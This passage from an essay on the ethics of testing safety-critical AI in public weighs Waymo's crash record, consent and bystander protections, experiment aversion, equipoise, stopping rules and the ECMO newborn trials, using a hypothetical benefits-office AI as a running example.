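Empty cars are a bigger problem, since they have no occupants to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in driverless crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang 2026) compared fairly severe crashes across all the companies that file federal reports. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of human drivers' crashes, and empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap. Waymo reasonably replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags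 fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries.

### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Slotkin hopes that self-driving cars could end crashes as a leading cause of death, but there is much less evidence about deaths than about injuries. Suppose a fleet drives *N* miles without a death. If its true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths is

$$e^{-rN}.$$

If a fleet's death rate is *r* per mile, its chance of driving *N* miles without a death is about *e*^(−*rN*). This chance falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3, so after *N* miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 3/*N*. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles (3 ÷ 1.2 × 100 million) without a death.

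Waymo has driven further than that, but there have been deaths. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) counted two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles, neither of which Waymo directly caused. Waymo's figures imply only about three serious or fatal crashes by June 2026, so there was probably at most one more fatal crash. With two deaths, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the upper bound over 271.3 million miles is 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles. The best estimate is 0.7, below the national rate, but the data don't yet rule out a rate nearly twice the national one.

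To bring the upper bound below 1.2, Waymo would need about 525 million miles with no further deaths. At its pace in the spring of 2026, it would reach that total in the autumn of 2027. But CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports another death, after a car in Dallas knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane in August. Dallas is not among the five areas in Waymo's figures, but adding this death without the Dallas miles would raise the upper bound to 2.9. Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, thinks that about 2 billion miles would be enough.

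Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo's death rate was worse than average, since two deaths in 127 million miles is more than one per 80 million, the figure for American drivers. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts a death against Waymo whenever one of its cars was in the crash, while the national figure counts each death once, however many drivers were involved. The IIHS data allow a fairer comparison. Human drivers in the same urban areas, away from freeways, were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have produced six fatal crashes, rather than two or three. If the count is two, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles, only just above the human rate, so by this standard Waymo may soon have enough miles.

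Defenders of deployment reply that nobody should wait for data on deaths when there is so much more data on injuries. Waymo has had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and fewer serious crashes should normally mean fewer deaths. That is reasonable, but injuries are still a surrogate for deaths, and the death rate could have fallen less than the injury rate. Two of Waymo's three serious crashes seem to have been fatal, compared with perhaps one in ten of human drivers' serious crashes, though three crashes are too few to conclude much. Liu suspects that robotaxi passengers are less likely to wear seat belts, and someone was unbelted in 5 of the 33 occupied cars in the IIHS sample.

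Waiting can also do harm. When its fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days. On that estimate, taking the fleet off the road for a year would lead to about 46 additional serious-injury crashes. It would also delay evidence about deaths, because the fleet can only add to its record by driving. According to Howe's *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?*, researchers in Toronto estimated that, in their most optimistic scenario, faster adoption across the United States would prevent over a million injuries in ten years. But that scenario assumes a very aggressive rollout, and most of its data come from big cities.

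Zipper's main reply is that cheap, pleasant robotaxis would make people travel more by car. If the cars were 20% safer but total driving rose by 30%, there would be 4% more crashes. This is a serious objection to a car that is only slightly safer than a human driver, but a weak one against Waymo. Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, so driving would have to increase more than fivefold to cancel the benefit. Zipper also argues that speed limiters, traffic cameras and better street design would save lives more cheaply. He is probably right about some of these, but cities can adopt them and still let Waymo operate.

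### How far the comparison with a drug trial holds

Waymo's record lacks several features of a drug trial that stops early for benefit. Nobody randomly assigned trips to Waymo or to human drivers, so the result depends on how well the benchmark matches Waymo's driving. Nobody decided in advance how large a difference, after how many miles, would be enough. No independent committee saw the results before the company did. Pedestrians and other drivers never agreed to take part.

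The lack of randomisation matters less because the difference is large. Factors other than who was driving could explain an 82% reduction only if they made Waymo's trips more than five times as safe as the benchmark trips. That is hard to believe, because Teoh and colleagues found nearly the same reduction in injury crashes with a much simpler benchmark. Researchers have also compared crash records to evaluate earlier safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. The size of the difference makes the missing stopping rule less important too, since nobody could get three serious crashes against an expected 58 by choosing a favourable moment to check the data.

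A randomised trial would be feasible, though. A ride-hailing service could randomly assign each willing passenger to a Waymo or a human driver. At the rates Waymo publishes, 5 million miles in each arm would produce about 3 injury crashes with the AI and 19 with human drivers. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in little more than a week. If both sets of cars carried the same sensors, the trial would also remove the problem of unreported crashes. Slotkin's argument implies that it would be wrong to assign anyone to the human arm. But most people who hail a car get a human driver anyway, so being assigned one would rarely leave a passenger worse off than now. The trial would be useful in a city that distrusts Waymo's benchmark, as long as the city didn't make everyone else wait for the result.

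Others use the drug-trial comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. Schneier quotes someone who co-wrote *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* and who argues that if a drug trial had caused as many deaths as self-driving cars have, somebody would surely have halted it and investigated, and that a drug company could not excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying that people die of cancer anyway. This fails as an argument about numbers. As several of Schneier's readers pointed out, people do die in cancer trials, and the relevant comparison is between deaths with the new drug and deaths without it.

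The author has a better point about procedure, because a drug company cannot decide alone that a death in its trial is unimportant. Developers of self-driving cars have faced a similar constraint, though a less predictable one. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues note that these two crashes were enough to shut down both companies' programmes.

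More seriously, Slotkin's argument can't justify the first driverless miles. When Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, it had hardly any driverless record. For new releases, the company relies on what it calls a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence such as test results, that the remaining risk is reasonable. Whether a safety case is enough is a separate question from whether to expand a service that already has a good record.

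The benefits office is in the position Waymo was in before 2020. Its AI has done well on old files but has never decided a live application. Wrongful refusals by caseworkers are a good reason to test the AI soon, but they don't show that the AI would wrongly refuse fewer people.

### Other companies and later versions

Waymo's record doesn't show that other companies' cars are safe. Waymo alone publishes the mileage that researchers need, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for Tesla's or Zoox's robotaxis. The doctors acknowledge this in their letter and ask for federal rules requiring every company to report its miles as well as its crashes.

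Evidence on other companies is sparse and hard to interpret. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough that someone might have called the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. But these are shares of crashes, not rates per mile, and Cruise drove in different places and years. Jang looked at rear-end crashes, in which human drivers hit the car in front as often as someone hits them from behind. Driverless cars hit the car in front only about 0.12 times as often as they were hit from behind. Without Waymo the ratio was similar, at 0.14, but the confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.45. This is encouraging about rear-end crashes, but these companies' cars could still crash more often than human drivers do.

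A company without a record therefore can't claim that delay is causing deaths, and it still has to show that its cars are safe. Koopman would apply the same standard to new software and "reset the odometer" after each major update. Waymo's recent record would probably meet that standard. Its published percentages imply that its total number of serious crashes was about three in both December 2025 and June 2026. Between those dates it drove roughly 100 million more miles, over which human drivers would have had about 21 such crashes.

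Slotkin also argues that a robot's mistakes are easy to correct, because a software update can fix every car at once. His example is Waymo's December 2025 recall, which came after its cars drove past stopped school buses. But in November 2026 the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, began investigating whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the new software was fully in place, although Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

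Remote workers also help the cars when the software is unsure. US Senator Edward Markey (2026) found that companies disclose little about these workers and asked NHTSA to investigate. Waymo's crash record reflects the software and its remote staff together. If Waymo or a rival expands with fewer remote staff per car, the old figures will be a weaker guide to the larger fleet's safety.

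## The case for permission and safeguards first

A surgeon who cannot tell which of two operations would be better for a patient still needs the patient's consent to perform either one. Her uncertainty removes the objection that she would knowingly be giving him the worse treatment, but it does not give her the right to operate. People who put permission first think the same holds for AI. A pedestrian who meets a driverless car has not agreed to anything, and neither Waymo's good crash record nor disagreement among experts changes that.

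Freedman required consent as well as equipoise, so an organisation that borrows equipoise from medicine but not the consent requirement is treating a necessary condition as a sufficient one. It would also be odd if uncertainty alone entitled a company to expose people to its system. The less a company tests its system in private, the less anyone knows how the system compares with a human, so a careless company could most easily claim equipoise. Freedman's requirement of expert disagreement only partly prevents this, as the early embryo-selection systems showed.

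This view needs a threshold, since nobody thinks the benefits office must ask permission to redesign a form. One answer is to limit the requirement to technologies that can seriously hurt people.

### Three principles borrowed from medicine

*Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) defines a technology as safety-critical if using it poses significant risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing, however its maker labels it. Carmakers often sell driver assistance as a convenience feature, and social media companies have described themselves as neutral hosts, but both kinds of product can do serious harm. The definition also covers harm from a product that works as intended, which engineers' definitions based on failure leave out. An AI that decides benefit claims would probably qualify, because a person who is denied benefits may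 lose their rent money, which is bad for their health.

Millar and Heppner accept that some technologies have to be tested in public, and propose three principles for doing so. They do not ask for randomised trials or lengthy testing before release.

The first requirement is more robust informed consent. Developers would have to tell people that they are subjects of an experiment, describe its nature, purpose and foreseeable risks, and give them a meaningful chance to opt out. The usual licence agreements would not be enough. In a study published in 2014, researchers altered the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users to see whether emotions spread through a social network. They defended the study by citing the data policy that users accept when they join, but that policy included no warning that Facebook might try to make users sadder.

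The second principle extends the medical idea of a standard of care to machines. A company testing a car should leave proven safety features in place, even when they inconvenience its engineers.

The third safeguard is reporting harmful events, as drug companies must do for serious adverse reactions. An industry could agree to halt a test when reported harms passed a set threshold. Public reports would also give people information to base their consent on.

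Millar and Heppner leave open whether these principles should be law, industry standards or good practice. The choice matters most for the threshold, because a company that sets its own threshold has an obvious reason to set it high.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. As Millar and Heppner recount, the software detected Herzberg but failed to classify her as a pedestrian, and it did not brake. The employee was distracted and did not brake in time. Prosecutors charged the employee, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, but they did not charge Uber.

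The car was a Volvo XC90, which comes with its own system for detecting an imminent collision and braking. The investigation found that Uber had disabled that system and other factory safety features while testing its software. Uber said disabling them made the car less likely to behave erratically. The chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety thought Herzberg might have lived if the Volvo system had been able to intervene.

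Consent would have done little to protect her. Uber could not have known that she would cross that road that night, and a warning sign would have helped only if she had seen it and had another way across. Reporting might have saved her if Uber's cars had already failed in similar ways and someone outside the company had the power to stop the tests in response. Otherwise, reporting would have helped only people who encountered the cars later.

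The principle about existing safeguards applies most directly. Uber's reason for switching one off had some merit, because two systems that can both brake may interfere with each other, and a car that brakes for no reason can cause a crash. The principle should therefore allow a company to switch off a safeguard if it replaces it with something equally protective. Uber relied on the employee, which was a poor substitute. Millar and Heppner cite studies, one published five years before the crash, showing that drivers' attention drifts, sometimes for 45 seconds or more, when a car does some of the driving.

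Equipoise could lead to the same conclusion, but only if the right options are compared. In 2018 experts could honestly disagree about whether self-driving cars would be safer than human drivers. Few would have thought an unproven self-driving car was safer with its emergency braking off and nothing as good in its place. A company could have made the test look acceptable by pointing to the disagreement about self-driving cars in general, but the rule about safeguards does not depend on which comparison is used.

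### People nobody can ask

Herzberg was a bystander, someone exposed to a system's risks without using it or consenting to them. *Prototype Ethics* (Mollen, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, explains why consent so often fails for bystanders. It covers technologies that developers test where people will use them, including self-driving cars on public roads, crime-predicting software in nightlife districts and experimental smart homes.

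According to Mollen, these tests all involve "coupling", meaning that once a test begins, a person can no longer choose, for example, to walk down a street without also being a research subject. How much this should worry us depends on how important the coupled options are and how much control she has over the link between them. A test on one of several parallel streets couples her participation to a trivial choice. In a home built as a laboratory, residents can leave the study only by moving house, which Mollen thinks violates the right to withdraw without penalty.

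An applicant can avoid the benefits office's AI only by giving up her claim, which is at least as important as being able to use a street. But her case is easier than Herzberg's in another respect, because the office knows who she is. Mollen describes an identification problem in public places, where researchers often cannot tell whom their test will affect and so can't inform those people, ask for their consent or check that the risks fall on them fairly. The benefits office has every applicant's name and address, so it can easily ask her, but she may not feel free to refuse. Her children are bystanders in the full sense, and they will also go short if the AI wrongly refuses her.

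Mollen's thesis concludes that real-world tests of AI systems need rules and independent oversight, but that developers cannot simply adopt the rules of medical research. Applied strictly, those rules would forbid much of this testing or require changes that could make it less informative. Mollen also finds no good reason to exempt developers from oversight just because they work outside a laboratory, want a product instead of scientific knowledge, or are not academics. If only academics face rules, organisations can avoid them by moving the same work outside academia. The thesis lays foundations for new rules but does not write them.

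Coupling also occurs outside experiments. If a city allows driverless cars on every street as an ordinary service, everyone who walks there is exposed to them. Someone who objects to coupling should object to this too, and probably more strongly, because nobody can avoid the cars by taking another street.

### Substitutes for consent

Notice is the easiest substitute for permission. A company testing self-driving cars can put signs on them and publish where and when it tests, and the benefits office can say in its letters that an AI will read applications. Notice respects people by not deceiving them, but it protects them only if they can act on what they learn. A cyclist who knows which roads the test cars use may be able to avoid them, but an applicant who needs the money gains little from knowing that an AI will read her form.

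Community consultation has a precedent in emergency medicine. Since 1996, US rules have allowed some trials on patients too ill to consent, if researchers first consult representatives of the community and publicise their plans. The trial must also offer those patients a prospect of direct benefit, which a pedestrian does not get from a test car. Consultation can improve a test, for instance by keeping cars away from schools in the afternoon, but the people consulted cannot consent for everyone else. People's answers also depend on what they are asked. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, a 2008 review, found that about half of the people in US surveys disagreed with such research in general, although more were willing to take part themselves than approved of it.

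Approval by elected officials has more authority. We accept many risks, such as cars driving faster than walking pace, because a legislature accountable to us has allowed them. Arizona shows the weakness of relying on this approval alone. In 2015 its governor, Doug Ducey, signed an executive order telling state agencies to support tests of self-driving cars, so Uber had an elected official's approval. But the order supported testing in general and did not approve a particular car with its emergency braking disabled. Officials can hardly weigh a risk that the company has not described to them.

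A right to a human decision comes closest to consent, since each person can use it for herself. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation included a qualified form of such a right for purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The benefits office could offer it by letting any applicant choose a caseworker, as long as that choice did not make her wait longer. A pedestrian has no equivalent, because she cannot ask for a street with only human drivers.

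This right can bias a trial's results. Suppose again that all of the AI's extra errors, 1 percentage point overall, fall on the one applicant in ten with an irregular work history. If half of those applicants chose a caseworker and everyone else stayed in, the trial would find a difference of only about half a point, and the office would underestimate the harm of using the AI for everyone. The office should still offer the choice, but it would have to record who opted out and be careful about applying the result to them.

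Compensation repairs harm without giving anyone a say. It works fairly well for the benefits office, which can repay the missing weeks and any late fees on the rent, and the prospect of paying gives the office a reason to catch errors early. It is poorly suited to a fatal crash. It also depends on reporting, because a person who never learns that an AI refused her claim, or that the refusal was a mistake, will not ask for compensation.

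None of these measures alone is as good as consent, though a sensible combination might be enough for modest risks. The benefits office could offer notice, a free choice of caseworker and automatic compensation. A company testing cars has to rely on public approval and safeguards, so it should face stricter rules about its safeguards.

### The A/B illusion

The main objection to this view is that it seems to punish organisations for testing the effects of their systems. A company that gives everybody an untested system often faces no review and little complaint, but people accuse it of using customers as guinea pigs if it gives the system to half of them and compares the results. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer named this pattern the A/B illusion, after the A/B tests in which companies randomly show people one of two versions of a product.

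In one of Meyer's examples, the publisher Pearson randomly assigned students at different schools to versions of its teaching software, some with encouraging messages and one without. The public criticised Pearson for this, though apparently nobody had complained about the earlier software, which had no messages, and few would have complained if every student had received them. The students who received no encouragement attempted more problems, so without the test Pearson might have given everyone a worse version.

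*Experiments and Consent* (2019), a blog post written after criticism of Uber's tests, applies this reasoning to the Herzberg case. It argues that Uber was at fault for putting a car on the road when it was nowhere near ready. The car could not anticipate jaywalkers and would not brake to soften a collision, so using it would have been wrong even if nobody was trying to learn anything. The post's general rule is that if an organisation may do A and may do B, it may run an experiment comparing them.

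The rule is attractive, but it applies only when both options are acceptable. Anyone who thinks an AI should not decide benefit claims without applicants' permission denies that the office may use it for everyone, so the rule gives them no reason to accept a trial. The rule does count against people who demand permission for a trial but not for full deployment. To be consistent, they have to demand at least as much for full deployment, where twice as many applicants face the AI and there is no comparison group to reveal its mistakes.

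Meyer draws a stronger conclusion in slides from a 2019 talk, arguing that organisations with captive audiences, such as schools, businesses and governments, often have an ethical obligation to experiment so that they learn what their policies do to people. Mollen sees the same captivity as a reason for suspicion. The two positions are compatible, because people who cannot leave have a strong claim to have policies checked for harm and an equally strong claim to protection during the check.

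### What people object to

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the illusion is real. In 16 studies with 5,873 people, each person read about only one decision and rated how appropriate it was from 1 to 5. The decision was either to adopt policy A for everyone, adopt policy B for everyone, or run an experiment comparing the two.

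In the first study, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of the precautions that prevent catheter infections. The 413 participants gave an average rating of 3.93 to printing the precautions on doctors' badges and 4.35 to displaying them on posters, but only 2.74 to assigning patients randomly to one or the other. In another scenario, a doctor chose between two approved blood pressure drugs, which participants knew only as "drug A" and "drug B", so they had no reason to prefer either. They still rated assigning the drugs randomly well below giving every patient the same drug. The effect shrank by about 30% when the scenario was set in a walk-in clinic where chance already determined which doctor, and so which drug, a patient got. Healthcare workers reacted much as the public did.

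In the four studies whose comments Meyer and colleagues classified, 18% of participants who read about an experiment complained about the lack of consent or notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy did, although those stories didn't mention anyone consenting either. About a quarter of those who read about an experiment complained that people were being treated like guinea pigs or otherwise experimented on improperly.

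In *Critical Condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) ran six studies of corporate experiments and reached the opposite conclusion. When people found every policy in an experiment acceptable, they accepted the experiment too, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one of the policies unacceptable, they rejected the experiment, though less strongly than they rejected that policy.

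The same three researchers explain the conflict in a blog post, *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019), using the example of a dessert that contains either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts, each dessert draws objections from 30%, but choosing between them at random draws objections from 60%, even though nobody in the example dislikes experiments.

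Seven of the scenarios from Meyer and colleagues allow a rough check. The fourth column below shows how many people would object to at least one of the two policies if objections to each were statistically independent.

| Scenario | Objected to A | Objected to B | Expected to object to A or B | Objected to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 22.9% | 21.2% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% |
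| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 35.0% | 36.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 18.4% | 16.7% |
| Reducing poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 32.1% | 35.0% |
| Teachers' wellbeing | 12.1% | 27.8% | 36.5% | 31.7% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 35.6% | 21.9% |

In most rows, dislike of the policies is enough to explain the objections to the experiment. The calculation slightly overestimates how many people dislike at least one policy, because people who dislike one are somewhat more likely to dislike the other. Dietvorst and colleagues allowed for this by asking 99 new people to rate both policies in each scenario. They estimated that a person's less favoured policy would score 3.44 on average, compared with 3.48 for the experiments.

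The remaining two scenarios, the hospital and the blood pressure drugs, showed the largest effect. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that the experiments in these scenarios differed from the alternatives in more than random assignment. Only in the experiment does the hospital director appear to withhold one of two life-saving reminders for no stated reason, and only there does the doctor seem unsure how to treat his patients. The point about the director is convincing, but the point about the doctor partly supports Meyer, because a doctor who gives everyone drug A has no better evidence and just doesn't say so. An office that runs a trial of its AI similarly admits that it does not know whether the AI works, and may lose trust that a less candid office would keep.

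Later studies have not settled the matter. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, avoided the dessert problem by having the same people judge both the policies and the experiment. They again found people who approved of both policies but disapproved of comparing them. Mažar and two colleagues (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, reported that the effect was not common. But Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, point out that the one direct replication in that paper did reproduce the effect. The other six tests changed several things at once, such as the number of questions and the tense of the story, so it is hard to tell why the effect disappeared.

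### Choosing for other people

*Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025), a German study, is the newest of these experiments to involve AI. Participants read several scenarios, including one about autonomous cars, and were asked which option was morally most appropriate. For the cars, 21% chose the experiment and 57% chose one of the two policies for everyone. This is weak evidence of aversion to experiments, because someone who simply thinks one policy is better will choose it. The scenario came from the earlier research and was about how to design autonomous vehicles, so the result is also little evidence of whether people would accept a trial of an AI against a human.

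Chlond and colleagues then showed that people's answers depend heavily on which question they are asked. Across all six scenarios, 28% of people called the experiment the most moral option, but 42% would have chosen it themselves. In one scenario, a programme helps poor households replace old refrigerators, and its managers can either send a reworded letter or put a reminder inside the appliance. Only 39% thought an experiment was the most moral way to decide. When 500 other people made the choice knowing that it might determine what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of 75 officials and charity workers. Some participants could later earn money by predicting the results, but raising the chance of this from 10% to 90% made no clear difference to their choices.

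This suggests that moral unease would not stop many trials, at least where the stakes are as low as a letter about a refrigerator. But the participants were choosing for other people, so it does not show that the households agreed. Someone who puts permission first would say that 72% of strangers cannot give permission on a household's behalf.

The benefits office could ask applicants for their views and, if *Critical Condition* is right, should ask about the AI before asking about random assignment. Applicants who would accept the AI for everyone, with a caseworker available on request, will probably accept a trial that randomly assigns half of them to it. If they would not accept the AI for everyone, explaining the value of randomised trials is unlikely to win them over, and the office would have learned that they object to the AI itself.

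## When the evidence already favours one side

An applicant who accepts the AI in principle can still ask the benefits office why half of the applicants should go to caseworkers if the managers already think the AI decides better. Nearly everyone agrees that evidence can become strong enough to make random assignment wrong. They disagree about how strong it has to be to rule out starting a trial, and how strong to require stopping one that is under way.

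### Believing and choosing

In 2002 the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argued that defenders of equipoise look for the wrong kind of uncertainty. In her example, a patient tests positive for a disease. To put numbers on it, suppose 1 in 100 patients like him has the disease, and the test detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. He has only about a 15% chance of being ill, so his doctor should believe that he is probably well. She may still be right to treat him if the disease is dangerous and the treatment is cheap and mild, because the decision doesn't depend only on whether he is probably ill.

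Hellman thought that equipoise concerns only belief, meaning whether experts know which treatment is better in general. A doctor has to choose a treatment for one patient, and she can do that with less evidence than she would need to know which is better in general. The doctor may be far from certain about a new drug and still consider it the better bet for her patient, given his age and other illnesses. Random assignment would then give him a 50% chance of getting the treatment she considers worse, even if experts remained uncertain.

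Four years later, Emily Evans and Alex John London replied that equipoise, properly understood, is also about choosing. Experts may be uncertain because they have not yet formed a judgement, or because their firm judgements conflict, as in the disputes Freedman had in mind. In the second case, a patient could reasonably follow either side. Evans and London conclude that he could also reasonably accept a random choice between the two treatments, and that forbidding it would be paternalistic. As in London's later work, the test applies to each patient separately. If a second illness makes one of the treatments dangerous for a patient, no expert would recommend it for him, and he may not join the trial even though experts remain divided about everyone else.

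Evans and London use the same standard for stopping. A patient may stay in the trial as long as at least a reasonable minority of experts who have seen the results so far would still recommend the treatment that is doing worse for someone like him. The statistician Joseph Kadane and two colleagues had already built this idea into a trial design. A computer stores the opinions of several experts, updates those opinions with each result, and never assigns a patient a treatment that none of the experts would now choose for him.

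This is a good answer to Hellman where experts disagree. It helps less where they agree that the evidence favours one side but is inconclusive. Suppose everyone who knows about benefit decisions reviews the old files and concludes that there is an 80% chance the AI is better. There is no dissenting minority, as there would be if 80% of experts favoured the AI and the rest did not. They would presumably all want the AI to decide their own claims, so random assignment would be wrong by Evans and London's test. But most would want more evidence before the office dismissed its caseworkers. Hellman seems right that whom they would choose for themselves and what the office should do are different questions.

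### What an 80% chance is worth

The expected harm from a trial in this position is easy to estimate. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 8 in 100 qualifying applicants, and the AI is 80% likely to wrongly refuse 6 and 20% likely to wrongly refuse 10. On average, the AI would wrongly refuse 1.2 fewer qualifying applicants per 100 (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2). In a trial with 5,000 qualifying applicants in each arm, we would expect 60 more wrongful refusals in the caseworkers' arm than if the office had used the AI for everyone from the start.

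Without a trial, the office would adopt the AI, with a one in five chance of causing 2 more wrongful refusals per 100 people and no comparison group to reveal them. A trial of this size would almost certainly show which system was better, so on average it would prevent 0.4 wrongful refusals per 100 later applicants (0.2 × 2). After 15,000 later applicants, this would make up for the trial's own 60 wrongful refusals. Over 100,000, it would prevent 400.

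If only 20,000 people will apply before the office changes its system again, a smaller trial is better. A trial with 1,000 qualifying applicants in each arm causes 12 wrongful refusals. Its result favours the worse option about one time in twenty, but it still prevents about 63 wrongful refusals among later applicants. The larger trial would cause 60 to prevent 80. Statisticians call everyone who could benefit from a trial's result, including its participants, the trial's "patient horizon". In their review *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2023), Robertson, Lee and colleagues complain that trial designers almost never take the prevalence of a disease into account, although it largely determines the horizon.

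The loss of 60 also depends on what would have happened without the trial. If the office would have kept its caseworkers, people in the caseworker arm lose nothing by joining, and people in the AI arm can expect to gain. Hellman's doctor could not count the 400, because none of them is her patient. A public office has more reason to count them, because it serves later applicants as well as present ones.

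### Looking at results along the way

As results arrive, the 80% will rise or fall, and somebody has to decide when it is high enough to stop. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. That threshold works for a single look at the data. Even if the AI and the caseworkers were equally accurate, the measured gap between them would drift up and down as files came in. A committee that checked five times, ready to stop as soon as the gap looked significant, would wrongly declare a winner about 14% of the time, and with twenty checks it would do so about 25% of the time. Stopping at a high point also tends to exaggerate how much better the winner is.

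Trialists therefore set a stricter boundary before the trial begins. Stuart Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every look, about 1.6% instead of 5% if there are five looks. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's method starts out extremely strict and relaxes later. At the first of five looks, it requires a difference that chance would produce about 5 times in a million, and at the last, one that chance would produce about 4 times in a hundred. Both methods keep the overall risk of declaring a false winner at 5%.

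These stopping boundaries protect later people from a false result, but people in the trial bear the harm of continuing it. Halfway through the benefits trial, the caseworkers might have wrongly refused 200 of 2,500 qualifying applicants and the AI 160 of another 2,500. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. With two planned looks at the data, O'Brien and Fleming's method would stop the trial at this one only if that figure were below about 0.5%, so the trial would continue. Yet someone who began with no opinion would now be almost 99% sure that the AI was better, and would expect about 40 more wrongful refusals in the caseworkers' arm than in the AI arm during the rest of the trial. Hellman's argument implies stopping. A follower of Freedman would ask whether an open-minded sceptic could still prefer the caseworkers, and the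 boundary roughly approximates the evidence needed to persuade that sceptic.

Adaptive randomisation is a compromise between stopping a trial and carrying on, in which more people are assigned to the arm that is doing better as results come in. In the oldest version, from the 1930s, the chance of being assigned to an arm equals the current probability that it is the better one, so an AI that is 80% likely to be better would get 80% of the next applicants. Robertson and colleagues simulated trials of two treatments that work for 25% and 35% of patients. Among 654 patients, an equal split produced 196 successes on average and this method produced 220. Giving everyone the better treatment from the start would have produced 229.

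In simulated trials with only 200 patients, the method assigned over 20 more patients to the worse treatment than to the better one about 14% of the time, twice as often as simple coin-tossing did. It can also mislead if conditions change during the trial. If March's applications are easier than January's, and by March most of them go to the AI, the AI will look better partly because its files were easier. In a simulation with a large trend of this kind, described by Robertson and colleagues, one patient-friendly method produced a false winner nearly 25% of the time. Other versions are much less affected by such trends, but they shift fewer people to the better arm.

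Some people object that an adaptive trial abandons equipoise, because assigning participants 80 to 20 favours one option. Robertson and colleagues answer that clinical equipoise never required an even split of opinion. They are right, but their answer would not satisfy Hellman, since the other 20% still get the option their own doctor thinks is probably worse.

### Three trials of a treatment for newborns

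The most famous trials of adaptive randomisation took place in the 1980s and tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO). An ECMO machine takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and pumps it back, which can keep a newborn alive while failing lungs recover. Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan had used it on newborns for years. Past records suggested that 80% or more of the sickest babies died on the usual treatment.

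Bartlett's team published a randomised trial in 1985 that assigned each baby's treatment as if by drawing a ball from an urn. The urn started with one ball for each treatment. Each survival added a ball for the treatment the baby had received, and each death added a ball for the other. The first baby got ECMO and lived. The second got the usual treatment and died, so the third had a 3 in 4 chance of ECMO. In total, 11 babies received ECMO and all survived, while only the second baby received the usual treatment.

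The design had protected the babies in the trial about as well as a randomised design can, but it convinced few other doctors. If one of the 12 babies was going to die whatever the treatment, there was a 1 in 12 chance that it would be the one without ECMO. A team in Boston therefore ran a second trial, published in 1989. It assigned babies in roughly equal numbers until four had died in one arm, and then gave every later baby the other treatment. British doctors were still not persuaded and ran a larger trial with ordinary randomisation, published in 1996. It stopped early on the advice of its data monitoring committee.

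| Trial | Deaths on usual treatment | Deaths on ECMO |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Boston, 1989, randomised phase | 4 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
| Boston, 1989, later phase | none assigned | 1 of 20 |
| United Kingdom, 1996 | 54 of 92 | 30 of 93 |

If the British babies on the usual treatment had died at the same rate as those on ECMO, about 24 fewer would have died. Before enrolling anyone, the British doctors could have read about 40 American babies on ECMO, of whom one had died. Hellman's standard would have ruled out the British trial, and probably the Boston one. In the British doctors' defence, few British hospitals offered ECMO, so most babies in the control arm got the treatment they would have got anyway. The old records had also proved unreliable, since 6 of the 10 Boston babies on the usual treatment survived, more than those records had suggested. The early American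 results would have led doctors to expect almost every baby on ECMO to live, but ECMO did much less well in Britain.

The doctors in Michigan and Britain each followed a defensible rule, but the two rules worked badly together. The Michigan trial spared its own participants as far as possible, but it left other doctors unconvinced, and many more babies then went without ECMO in later trials. Robertson and colleagues report that the controversy also put researchers off adaptive randomisation for about 20 years.

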